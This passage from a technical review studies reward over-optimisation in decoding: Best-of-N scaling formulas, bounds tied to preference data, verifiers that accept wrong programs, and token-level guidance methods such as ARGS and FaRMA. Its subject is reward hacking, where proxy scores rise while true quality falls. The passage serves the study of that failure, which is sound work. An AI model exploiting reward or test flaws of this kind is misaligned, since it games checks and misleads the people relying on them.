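*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) uses a definition closer to decoding. Given a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the reference policy does. With the base model as the reference, hacking in the worked example begins only beyond about N = 700, where the true reward falls below its unguided level of 0.50. By the definition of Khalaf and colleagues, it begins at N = 31. A developer who compared guided output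 only with unguided output would miss most of the decline.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to be safe under unlimited optimisation. They consider a highly capable agent that knows its environment and picks whatever policy maximises a fixed proxy. An outcome counts as catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold that even a random policy could meet. Their theorem gives a minimum number of bits, which grows with the difficulty of identifying a safe outcome and with the number of alternatives the proxy must cover in case the agent cannot reach that outcome. They argue that this minimum is impractically large in complex environments.

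The main theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome doesn't help predict any other. This is false for text, which is why reward models are useful. A model that has learned to recognise one wrong proof can often recognise a similar one. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, but the groups are still independent of each other. Best-of-N is also far from unlimited optimisation, since it can only return something the base model wrote in N attempts.

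Another of their results, which they call Goldilocks' Law, carries over more directly. It concerns an agent that maximises λ times the expected proxy reward minus the KL divergence from a starting distribution, the same trade-off as in reward-guided decoding, with λ in place of β. They prove that even a proxy with very little information about the true reward can improve on the starting distribution if λ is suitably small, provided only that the starting policies sometimes differ in true reward. The theorem guarantees that some such proxy exists, but doesn't show that any given reward model is one. By the covariance formula, weak tilting with a given reward model helps if its scores have a positive covariance with the true reward among the base model's responses to the prompt.

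## How much selection can a reward model bear before true quality falls?

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that run Best-of-N with thousands of candidates. In the first large experiment, true reward rose, peaked and fell, and larger reward models moved the peak to a higher divergence. Later work hasn't always found a decline. When answers are either right or wrong, accuracy often levels off instead of falling. Some recent reward models were still improving the output at the largest N tested, although that N was usually small.

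### Best-of-60,000

Gao and colleagues took their 6-billion-parameter gold reward model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models on human feedback. A base model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions, and they always labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They labelled 100,000 pairs, kept a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

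With d as the square root of the KL divergence, one formula fitted the Best-of-N curves for all the proxies:

R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the unguided base model, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. α sets how steeply the reward climbs at first, and β sets how quickly the climb slows and reverses. The slope of R is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/2β, so R peaks at a divergence of (α/2β)², where the gain is α²/4β. (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the peak.) The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak.

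The table uses invented coefficients. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, true quality peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which Best-of-N reaches at about N = 147. The last column halves β to 0.1.

| N | KL (nats) | Gain, β = 0.2 | Gain, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.76 | 1.35 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.53 | 1.53 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0.00 | 1.60 |

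Halving β from 0.2 doubles the height of the peak but moves it from N = 147 to N = 24 million, because N grows exponentially with the divergence. Lowering β to just 0.18 would move the peak to about N = 380. The best N is therefore hard to estimate, but missing it by a moderate amount reduces the gain only slightly. With β = 0.2, Best-of-16 achieves 90% of the maximum gain and Best-of-1,000 achieves 95%.

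The strongest evidence for the formula is that it predicted later results. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then ran Best-of-N up to N = 60,000, and the new results fitted. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. The formula for gold reward can't describe a curve that levels off, because for any positive β the gain must eventually fall.

These curves are averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are much more erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", Best-of-100 and Best-of-1,000 returned a description of a tornado, and Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole. The pothole had a higher gold score (0.55) than the sponge (0.48), though most people would say that the sponge is the right answer. When gold scores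 are used to measure quality, errors like this are recorded as improvements.

### What moves the peak

As the proxies grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. β fell, so larger proxies reached better gold scores and over-optimisation began at a higher divergence. Size therefore matters under heavy selection, at least within this family. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true reward mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, since Gaussian noise alone would never cause it. If so, the fall in β means that larger proxies score such responses more accurately.

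More preference data also raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below it, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693 on held-out pairs. Adding new comparisons helped more than training longer on the same ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss down to 0.686 and four passes brought it to 0.684, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it down to 0.655. Above the threshold, larger proxies generally improved faster with more data. They did not need much less data to reach it, although Gao and colleagues mention that some of their unpublished results contradict this.

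They also suspected that two proxies with the same held-out loss would withstand selection equally well, regardless of the model size and data used to reach that loss. Their results at N = 1,000 support this only weakly. If it held generally, developers could compare reward models by held-out loss, which is easy to measure. But the examples in earlier sections show how two reward models with the same average accuracy can rank the best-scoring responses very differently.

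The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for base models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same too. The larger model gained less from selection because its responses were better to begin with. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Reinforcement learning produces more divergence than Best-of-N for a similar effect on reward, and its gold reward followed a slightly different formula, R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d). The two methods look more alike in a plot of gold reward against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the two rewards, but its gold reward reaches a higher peak.

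### How much gain can the preference data support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one for the best gain that a developer can achieve. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence, the attainable gain grows as

√( min( log M, K ) )

With plenty of data, the divergence K limits the gain, which grows as √K, as in the early part of Gao's curve. Once K exceeds log M, the amount of data limits the gain instead.

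The rule comes from a simplified model with a large set of possible responses. Each has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The base model picks among the suitable responses without knowing their rewards. Aouad and colleagues prove that the average gain Δ over the base model satisfies

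Δ ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

regardless of how the developer uses the comparisons.

The proof has two halves. The half about divergence starts from a general inequality for a function f and two distributions, here the guided one q and the base model's p₀:

E_q[ f ] ≤ KL(q ‖ p₀) + ln E_p₀[ e^f ]

Let f = t · (R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Because the base model chooses without regard to reward, R follows the original bell curve under p₀, and the last term is at most t²σ²/2. The left side is t · Δ, so dividing by t gives

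Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

For the half about data, note that M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which 2pM on average suit the prompt. Nobody knows anything about the other responses, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, the largest value of R − μ among the suitable responses that appear in the comparisons, or zero if they are all below the mean. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, which gives

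E[ e^(tZ) ] ≤ (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2)

Since t · E[Z] is at most ln E[e^(tZ)], it follows that

Δ ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the earlier expression with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same minimisation completes the proof.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come close to this limit by comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses. The two bounds differ asymptotically by a factor of at most √2. Noisy labels do not change the growth rate.

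The upper bound never falls as K increases, so it doesn't explain over-optimisation. In the construction that approaches it, the proxy reward is the expected gold reward given the comparisons. Any gain in average proxy reward is then an equal gain in average gold reward, so stronger selection does no harm. Aouad and colleagues advise developers to let K grow in step with log(pM) and warn that a faster increase risks over-optimisation. The theorem supports the limit on K, because a larger budget brings no further gain, but it doesn't describe the systematic errors in real reward models that cause over-optimisation.

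### How well the rule fits, and how slowly the gain grows

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Instruct write 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into 300 comparisons per prompt. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled the comparisons. They trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they then found the highest average gold reward on 128 new prompts at any N up to 8,192. A developer without a gold model couldn't choose N this way, so the results show what each proxy can achieve when N is chosen well.

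They fitted the formula a + b · √(log M) to ten values of M and compared it with three alternatives. The table shows each formula's R² (the share of the variation it accounts for) under Best-of-N.

| Reward model and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noiseless | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

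With noiseless labels, the proposed formula had an R² of 0.989 for the 1.7B proxy and 0.972 for the 4B proxy. The reward-tilted distribution gave similar results to Best-of-N. The paper's headline range of 97 to 99% covers only the noiseless runs, and R² in the noisy runs was between 0.947 and 0.963. In both noisy settings with the 0.6B proxy, log M fits slightly better than the square root of log M, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

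The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. It distinguishes log M from √(log M) much less clearly, because the two are nearly linear functions of each other over this range. With a free intercept and slope, one can be fitted to the other with an error of at most about 4% of the total rise. Yet their forecasts differ considerably. Repeating the improvement that came from going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take 150 million comparisons if the gain follows log M, and 1.2 billion if it follows √(log M).

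Either way, the returns diminish quickly. Over the whole 500-fold increase in data, √(log M) rises only from 2.53 to 3.55, or by 40%. The first 64-fold increase, to 38,400 comparisons, brings 70% of that rise. Doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 would add less than a tenth of it. (These percentages describe the rise in √(log M). The gain itself could grow by more or less than 40%, because the fitted formula includes an intercept.)

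The design makes it difficult to tell what M measures. Aouad and colleagues added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. They updated the network once for every 600 comparisons, so a reward model received one update on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest. The improvement could come from more comparisons, more varied prompts or longer training. Gao's test with repeated passes suggests that longer training alone doesn't help much, but it used different models and datasets.

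The link between the theorem and the experiment is also looser than the high R² values suggest. The theory allows gains only from responses that appear in the comparisons, but all the test prompts in the experiment were new. The gain therefore came entirely from the reward models' ability to generalise, which the theory represents only through the probability p. Because N = 8,192 limits K to 8.0 nats, the data would stop being the limit at about 1,500 comparisons if p were 1. Gains continued up to 300,000 comparisons, so either p is below about 0.5% or the reward models were well short of the theoretical limit. The gold rewards weren't quite Gaussian either, as their distributions were skewed towards low scores on all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined.

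Both experiments trained the proxies on responses from the same base model that the proxies later guided, an advantage that someone who downloads a public reward model usually doesn't have. Each study also used a single family of proxies and a gold model in place of people. Best-of-N and tilting both drew only on responses that the base model had written, so neither study shows how reliable the same reward models would be under a search that constructs unusual text.

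### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Researchers do not need a gold model when answers can be checked. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), an early study of this kind, replaces the reward model with unit tests and samples programs until one passes. Stroebl and colleagues selected programs using the original tests from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and used much more thorough tests of the same tasks to decide whether the selected programs were correct.

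Some wrong programs pass the original tests. One solution in the study was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to whole numbers, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. More attempts don't reduce the share of passing programs that are wrong, so this share limits accuracy. The share was higher for weaker models, so many of them couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling.

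Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for accuracy on a single task. Suppose the base model is right with probability p, and the verifier (the test or model that checks answers) accepts right answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f. The chance that it accepts any given sample is s = τp + f(1 − p). If the decoder returns one of the accepted samples at random, or nothing when there are none, the chance of returning a right answer is

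(τp / s) · ( 1 − (1 − s)^N )

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, and the second is the chance that at least one sample is accepted. The first doesn't depend on N and the second only grows as N increases, so accuracy levels off but can't fall.

Stroebl and colleagues nevertheless report that curves of accuracy minus a penalty for returning wrong programs bend downwards, with the best number of attempts often below 10. The table assumes that half of the tasks are easy (p = 0.5) and half are hard (p = 0.01), and that the tests accept every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. It scores a correct program as 1, a wrong one as −4 and no program as 0.

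| Attempts allowed | Right program | Wrong program | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 4% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 38% | 7% | 0.11 |
| 10 | 51% | 21% | −0.34 |
| 100 | 56% | 44% | −1.20 |

The first attempts solve most of the easy tasks. Later attempts go almost entirely to the hard ones, where five out of six passing programs are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. With a penalty of four for a wrong answer, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. So whether true quality falls depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which Stroebl and colleagues don't estimate for any real application. Best-of-N always returns an answer, so a penalty for wrong answers wouldn't by itself make its quality fall as N grows.

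Using programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released, Iyengar finds that across 17 models, the share of wrong programs that pass the HumanEval tests rises with the model's accuracy, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar describes this as a replication of Stroebl's result, but Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve. Both trends can hold because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. If all right programs pass, 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

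Using more judges raises the maximum accuracy of selection only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar used data in which eight language models judged answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and compared one verdict from a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such verdicts. On GPQA, the majority raised accuracy by 1.2 points at N = 4 and by 4.8 points at N = 64. On MATH-500, it changed accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote tended to accept them too.

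### When accuracy can fall

A verifier that only accepts or rejects answers can't make accuracy fall, but selecting by a reward model's scores can, as Best-of-N with OASST did on GSM8K. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) works out exactly when this can happen for answers that are either right or wrong. The analysis uses the ROC curve, which plots T, the share of right answers scoring above a threshold, against F, the share of wrong answers scoring above it. As the threshold drops from the top score to the bottom one, both shares rise from 0 to 1.

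If the base model is right with probability π, the accuracy of Best-of-N on one prompt is

1 − (1 − π) · N · ∫ [ (1 − π)(1 − F) + π(1 − T(F)) ]^(N−1) dF, taken from 0 to 1

The subtracted term is the probability that the selected answer is wrong. Any of the N samples could be the one selected, and each is wrong with probability 1 − π. The bracket is the probability that another sample scores lower than a wrong answer at position F, and all N − 1 other samples must score lower for that answer to be selected. The integral averages over the positions of wrong answers.

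The slope of the ROC curve at a given score shows how much more common that score is among right answers than among wrong ones. If the slope never increases as the threshold falls, an answer with a higher score is always at least as likely to be right. Dorner and colleagues prove that Best-of-N accuracy then never declines as N grows. Accuracy can therefore decline only if, in some range of scores, higher-scoring answers are less often right. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that Best-of-N does as well as it can at every N when the reward model ranks every response correctly. It also shows that such a reward model can be worse than a less accurate one for reinforcement learning.

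If the curve starts at T = 0, its slope L at that point determines where accuracy ends up:

limit for large N = L · π / ( L · π + 1 − π )

For a base model that is right 30% of the time, the limit is 81% if top scores are ten times as common among right answers as among wrong ones, and 46% if they are twice as common. If they are half as common, accuracy ends up at 18%, below the unguided level, even if the reward model separates right answers from wrong ones very well at lower scores. For an accept-or-reject verifier, L is τ/f, and the limit equals Iyengar's ceiling. If τ is larger than f, the ROC curve is a steep line followed by a shallower one, so its slope never increases and accuracy can't decline.

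The precision of the top scores varies a lot between tasks. Iyengar tested Weaver, which combines the scores of many weaker verifiers into one. On MATH-500, picking the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86 to 93% accuracy for N from 4 to 64, while picking among the answers that judges accepted gave about 81%. On GPQA, picking the highest Weaver score gave about 43%, compared with 46 to 49% for a single judge's verdict.

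Dorner and colleagues compared two verifiers of different sizes, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, on GSM8K answers from Qwen3-1.7B. They prompted each verifier to rate every answer from 0 to 10 and averaged five ratings. The two verifiers gave the same accuracy when N was small, but a noticeable gap opened as N grew, so a comparison using only a few samples would have missed the difference. Both verifiers were general language models following a prompt, and trained reward models might behave differently.

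### Reward models that kept improving the output

Several recent papers report Best-of-N curves with no decline. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million preference pairs, using both Qwen3 and Llama backbones. They tested the models on the five tasks of Frick's correctness test. Many older reward models had improved results on the programming tasks at first, then made them worse as N grew. With the new models, accuracy kept rising with N on every task, except with the 1.7B model on GPQA. Size alone doesn't explain this exception, since the 0.6B model didn't have the same problem.

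Better data probably explains much of this improvement. Liu and colleagues had people check some of the pairs using search engines and other tools, then used language models guided by those judgments to filter the rest. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought no improvement on reward-model benchmarks. About 290,000 filtered pairs were enough to beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The number of comparisons is therefore a poor guide to robustness when their quality varies. This problem didn't arise in Aouad and colleagues' experiments, because the gold model that supplied the labels also defined true quality.

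But Frick's test provides only 32 responses per prompt, which limits the divergence to 2.5 nats. *AgentV-RL* (2026) goes further, to N = 128, where the divergence is 3.9 nats. Its verifier is an agent built on Qwen3-4B, and accuracy was still rising between N = 32 and N = 128. The rise was clearest on AIME24, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, where accuracy reached 53.3%. With so few problems, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. In the invented example with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the curve would still be rising at 3.9 nats, just short of its peak. Both papers' results are consistent with a decline at N = 1,000 or beyond.

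A flat curve can also mean that the extra samples are wasted because the reward model doesn't select better responses. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) predicts Best-of-N curves up to N = 30 from the correlation between the reward model's scores and the quality of the responses. The average prediction error was 2.9% over 15 combinations of task and reward model. In two of these combinations, the positive and negative correlations nearly cancelled out, and quality, measured by word overlap with a reference text, hardly changed with N. The paper calls this extreme reward hacking, but it isn't over-optimisation by the definition used here, because the true reward didn't fall.

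Developers can't always trust a rising curve to continue at larger N. Gao's formula correctly predicted results at N = 60,000 from data up to N = 1,000, but Dorner and colleagues prove that such extrapolation can't work in general. For any scoring rule whose accuracy levels off below 100%, and any tested range of N, there are other scoring rules that would give almost identical results over that range and then reach 100% accuracy or fall to zero. As N grows, accuracy depends less on how the reward model ranks ordinary answers and more on how it ranks the few with the highest scores.

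The theorem covers any scoring rule, while Gao and colleagues averaged over many prompts with reward models of a single design, which may be why their curves were regular. Iyengar's forecasts show that the method of selection matters too. He predicted the success of software agents with up to 16 attempts per task from a pilot of two to six. When a verifier accepted or rejected each attempt, his formula was off by 2.7 percentage points on average, compared with 6.7 for a simple power law fitted to the pilot. When the decoder picked the attempt with the highest score, as Best-of-N does, the power law did better, with an error of 1.6 points compared with 3.3 for his formula.

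## Does over-optimisation also occur when the reward steers tokens or reasoning steps?

It does, but strong token-level guidance often fails in a different way first. When the decoder adjusts every token, too much weight on the reward can lower even the proxy reward, because the score of a partial response is a poor predictor of the score of the finished one. Over-optimisation can only appear where guidance raises the proxy reward, and an experimenter can only detect it by judging the text with something other than the guiding reward model. The personalisation experiment by Rezk and colleagues is one of the few that meet both conditions. With one reward model, the guided titles usually scored higher than the unguided ones but overlapped less with the original titles.

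### The score of an unfinished response

Best-of-N only needs scores for finished responses. ARGS, the token-level method of Khanov and colleagues, applies the same kind of reward model to prefixes (the beginnings of responses). Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, argue that training puts no constraint on prefix scores. The Bradley–Terry loss contains only the scores of complete responses. A token's contribution to the reward is the change it makes to the prefix score:

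contribution of token i = r(x, y₁…yᵢ) − r(x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

The contributions have to add up to the final score, but infinitely many sets of contributions meet this condition. In the paper's example, every prefix scores zero and the last token adds the whole reward. Best-of-N would work normally with this reward model, but token-level guidance would have no effect until the last token.

Prefix scores can also favour the worse response. Suppose a full response that opens with "Yes" scores 2 and one that opens with "No" scores −1, but the prefix "Yes" scores −3 and the prefix "No" scores 3. The training loss is the same as with sensible prefix scores. At the ARGS setting of w = 1.5, the six-point gap adds 9 to the token score of "No" relative to "Yes", so the decoder opens with "No" unless the base model assigns "Yes" more than 8,000 times the probability of "No".

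Real reward models aren't this bad, because a network that has learned to recognise good responses will also recognise some good beginnings. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Outcomes to Processes*. They cut both responses in each preference pair from the helpful and harmless dialogue dataset to the same length, then counted how often the reward model scored the preferred response's beginning higher. It did so in 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, compared with about 50% for guessing.

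No useful reward model could reach 100%, the ideal that Xie and colleagues call score consistency. Suppose one prefix can lead to both the best and the worst response, and another leads to a mediocre one. Consistency requires the first prefix to score at least as high as the second because it can lead to the best response, but no higher because it can also lead to the worst, so the two must tie. Since most short prefixes can lead to good or bad responses, a perfectly consistent reward model would score nearly all of them the same. Reward models also disagree with many of the labels on complete responses, so 60% at 50 tokens may not be far below what is achievable.

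The low figures are partly due to how little information a few tokens contain. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 stand in for human judges and compare the first five tokens of responses. Their choice matched the eventually preferred response less than 45% of the time. The point where the text is cut also affects the score. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025), which studies models that describe images, notes that a good partial response can score below a worse one just because it stops in the middle of a word. It guides decoding with two reward models, one for invented objects and one for missed objects.

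The effect on output quality can be large. Xie and colleagues guided two Llama 3.2 models on GSM8K, with GPT-4 checking the answers.

| Method | 1B: proxy reward | 1B: accuracy (%) | 3B: proxy reward | 3B: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −2.45 | 54.0 | −0.85 | 61.5 |
| ARGS | −3.82 | 45.5 | −1.34 | 55.0 |
| Best-of-8 | −2.35 | 50.5 | 0.15 | 62.0 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.52 | 63.5 | 2.65 | 70.5 |

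ARGS lowered accuracy with both base models, while Best-of-16 raised it by about nine points. The reward model's scores could therefore identify good solutions once they were finished. ARGS also lowered the proxy reward, so its drop in accuracy wasn't over-optimisation. The accuracies are all multiples of half a point, which suggests that there were 200 questions. The standard error would then be about 3.5 points, so the dip at Best-of-8 with the smaller model may be chance.

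### Training the reward model on prefixes

Rashid and colleagues (2024) propose a direct remedy, which is to cut each preference pair at every length and train the reward model to score the beginning of the preferred response higher than the beginning of the other. They tested this on summaries by GPT-2 Large and dialogue by Llama-2-7B, and scored the output with a separate reward model for whole responses. On summaries, the average reward was −0.11 without guidance, 1.57 with ARGS and 2.36 with the new method, with standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3. GPT-4 rated the new method's summary better than that of ARGS 73% of the time.

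On dialogue, the benefit nearly disappeared. The new method scored −0.88 and ARGS −0.97, with standard errors of 0.19, and when both chose tokens greedily they tied at −0.97. Best-of-N scored 0.17. Rashid and colleagues also prove that sampling with the new reward model doesn't produce the reward-tilted distribution over whole responses. Each token's probability is proportional to a ratio of two tilted distributions, one over prefixes that include the token and one over prefixes that stop just before it, and the two distributions come from different optimisation problems. The guarantee that tilting gives the most reward for a given divergence therefore doesn't apply.

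Xie and colleagues tried essentially the same remedy on dialogue, as a simplified version of their own method, and the results got worse. With a 3B base model, GPT-4 judged ARGS output at least as good as unguided output in 56.3% of cases, compared with 46.0% after plain training on prefixes. With an 8B base model, the figure fell from 52.7% to 47.7%. In one example, a recipe for scrambled eggs with tomatoes broke down into repeated words.

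One likely cause is the labels. Copying the label of a whole response to its first five tokens trains the reward model to score one beginning higher, even when the difference in quality came much later. Xie and colleagues therefore drop a pair of prefixes if the scores from a second, larger reward model contradict the copied label. They weight the remaining pairs by the inverse of the entropy (uncertainty) of the second model's preference, so a pair whose scores differ by three points counts 3.6 times as much as one whose scores are nearly equal.

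With the filter, ARGS reached 57.0% and 55.3%, little better than with the original reward model. A search that scores short chunks of text instead of tokens improved more, from 68.0% to 74.3% and from 66.0% to 70.3%. These percentages appear to come from 300 prompts, which would give each a standard error of nearly three points. The retrained models' consistency rose to about 65% at 50 tokens, but at five tokens it was above 55%, hardly different from the 57% measured before.

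### The best continuation or the average one?

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the Waterloo group, shows how prefix training can go wrong even with correct labels. Its counterexample has four responses, of which A is the best. The data contain three comparisons, in which A beats B, B beats C, and B beats D. A, C and D begin with the same words, so that shared beginning belongs to the winner once and to the loser twice. The reward model therefore learns to prefer B's beginning two to one, and the decoder avoids the only beginning that leads to A.

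They make a similar objection to controlled decoding, whose value function predicts the average reward the response will get if the base model finishes it. Suppose one token leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The value function gives the first token 0 and the second 4, although the best response, with a reward of 6, starts with the first token.

Whether that is a mistake depends on whether guidance continues. The safe token is better if nothing steers the later tokens, but with continued guidance the decoder has a good chance of reaching the 6. A large β gives more weight to a chance of a very high reward, so the reward-tilted distribution favours the risky token here once β exceeds about 0.34.

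Rashid and colleagues' method, FaRMA, instead trains each prefix score to equal the highest score among the prefix's one-token extensions. If training succeeds perfectly, a prefix gets the score of its highest-scoring completion. Computing this maximum would be far too slow with an ordinary reward model, which needs a separate pass for each candidate token. FaRMA's reward model, like GenARM's, scores every token in the vocabulary at once, so it needs only one pass per step.

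The table shows the main results. CARDS samples text in short segments and keeps only those that score well enough. Overlap is the average similarity (ROUGE-L) between ten responses to the same prompt, so a lower figure means more varied output.

| Method | Summaries: reward | Minutes | Dialogue: reward | Minutes | Dialogue: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 | 0.29 |
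| Controlled decoding | 1.15 | 29 | 1.24 | 27 | – |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 | 1.41 | 26 | – |
| Prefix-trained (2024) | 1.56 | 31 | 1.63 | 31 | – |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 | 0.24 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 17 | 1.92 | 20 | 0.86 |

The speed-up is clearer than the differences in reward, especially on dialogue, where each average comes from 50 responses and has a standard error of up to 0.19. A FaRMA reward model half the size of the base model still raised the dialogue reward to 1.41, only slightly more than one standard error above the reward without guidance.

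Rashid and colleagues prove that under FaRMA, the beginning of the best response never scores below any other prefix, where the best response is the one with the highest proxy reward. If the reward model overrates a bad response, a perfectly trained FaRMA model gives at least the inflated score to every prefix that could lead to it, however unlikely the base model is to write that response. A value function would give such an unlikely response almost no influence. FaRMA should therefore be more vulnerable to rare errors than controlled decoding, but the experiments use only one guidance strength per task and don't test this.

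### What happens as guidance gets stronger

Khanov and colleagues varied the weight w in ARGS and found that average reward rose up to a point and then fell. The same reward model guided decoding and computed this average, so the proxy reward itself fell, although the curve looks like a Best-of-N curve past its peak. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large w favours short-term reward at the expense of the response as a whole. The decoder maximises the score of the next prefix, and high-scoring prefixes can still lead to a low-scoring response.

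They also tracked coherence, measured as the similarity between prompt and response according to a separate embedding model. Coherence held up at w = 0.5 and 1 but dropped when w became too large. This measure is independent of the reward model, but a response can be on topic and still be wrong. GPT-4 judged only the responses generated at w = 1.5, so there is no independent measure of overall quality at other values of w. They chose w by its average reward on validation data, which can't detect over-optimisation.

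One of the published examples may show over-optimisation. When asked about winter gloves, the guided model recommends leather ones and then writes seven sentences in a row that begin with "They are also", praising the gloves as waterproof, durable, warm and versatile. The unguided response is a request for clarification. A reward model might well score the list higher, and some people might prefer it too.

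In smaller experiments with OPT models, Khanov and colleagues guided decoding with a 125-million-parameter reward model and scored the outputs with a 350-million-parameter one. Guidance still raised the average reward. But the two reward models came from the same family and were trained on the same data, so they probably share many errors.

Xu and colleagues found that ARGS is much more fragile on longer responses. With the Tulu 2 models, w = 1.5 produced gibberish, and 0.4 was the largest weight that didn't. This is partly because ARGS considers the ten most likely tokens even when the base model is nearly certain of the next one, and the other nine may make no sense. At w = 1.5, a token with a probability of 0.1% overtakes one with 99% if the reward model scores the prefix ending in it 4.6 points higher. At w = 0.4, the difference has to be 17 points. The safe weight also depends on the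 reward model's scale, so neither weight is a general recommendation.

For GenARM, Xu and colleagues varied the balance between two reward models, for helpfulness and harmlessness, but not the overall strength of the guidance. The exponent on helpfulness ran from 0 to 1 while that on harmlessness ran from 5 to 0. GPT-4, which had no part in the guidance, judged the two qualities separately on 500 prompts, and improving one tended to worsen the other. The main comparison used only β = 1, so it is unknown how GenARM behaves when the overall guidance becomes too strong.

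Two related papers measured fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts the text well. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) guides image-language models with a learned reward. Perplexity changed little over the strengths tested, but the search was bounded and did not include very strong guidance. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) covers a wider range, but for classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the effect of an instruction on the model's predictions and uses no reward model. On all seven tasks, perplexity under GPT-2 was lowest at a guidance weight of 0.5. At a weight of 4, it was 3.6 to 11.2 times its minimum. On most tasks, the share of responses that followed the instruction also declined at high weights, because guidance overshot the target. By analogy, reward guidance might improve fluency when mild and severely reduce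 it when strong.

Diversity can collapse even when reward is high, and average reward doesn't measure this loss. In the table above, CARDS has the highest reward on dialogue, but its ten responses to a prompt were almost copies of one another, with an overlap of 0.86 compared with 0.29 for unguided output. On summaries, the overlap was 0.49 compared with 0.20.

### When the guide is also the judge

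The choice of judge may also have raised CARDS's reward relative to FaRMA's. Rashid and colleagues scored all the output with a reward model for whole responses. A different model guided FaRMA, but CARDS and ARGS use reward models of this kind. The judge itself probably guided CARDS, because the threshold that CARDS had to reach was the average reward, on the judge's scale, of a model trained with DPO.

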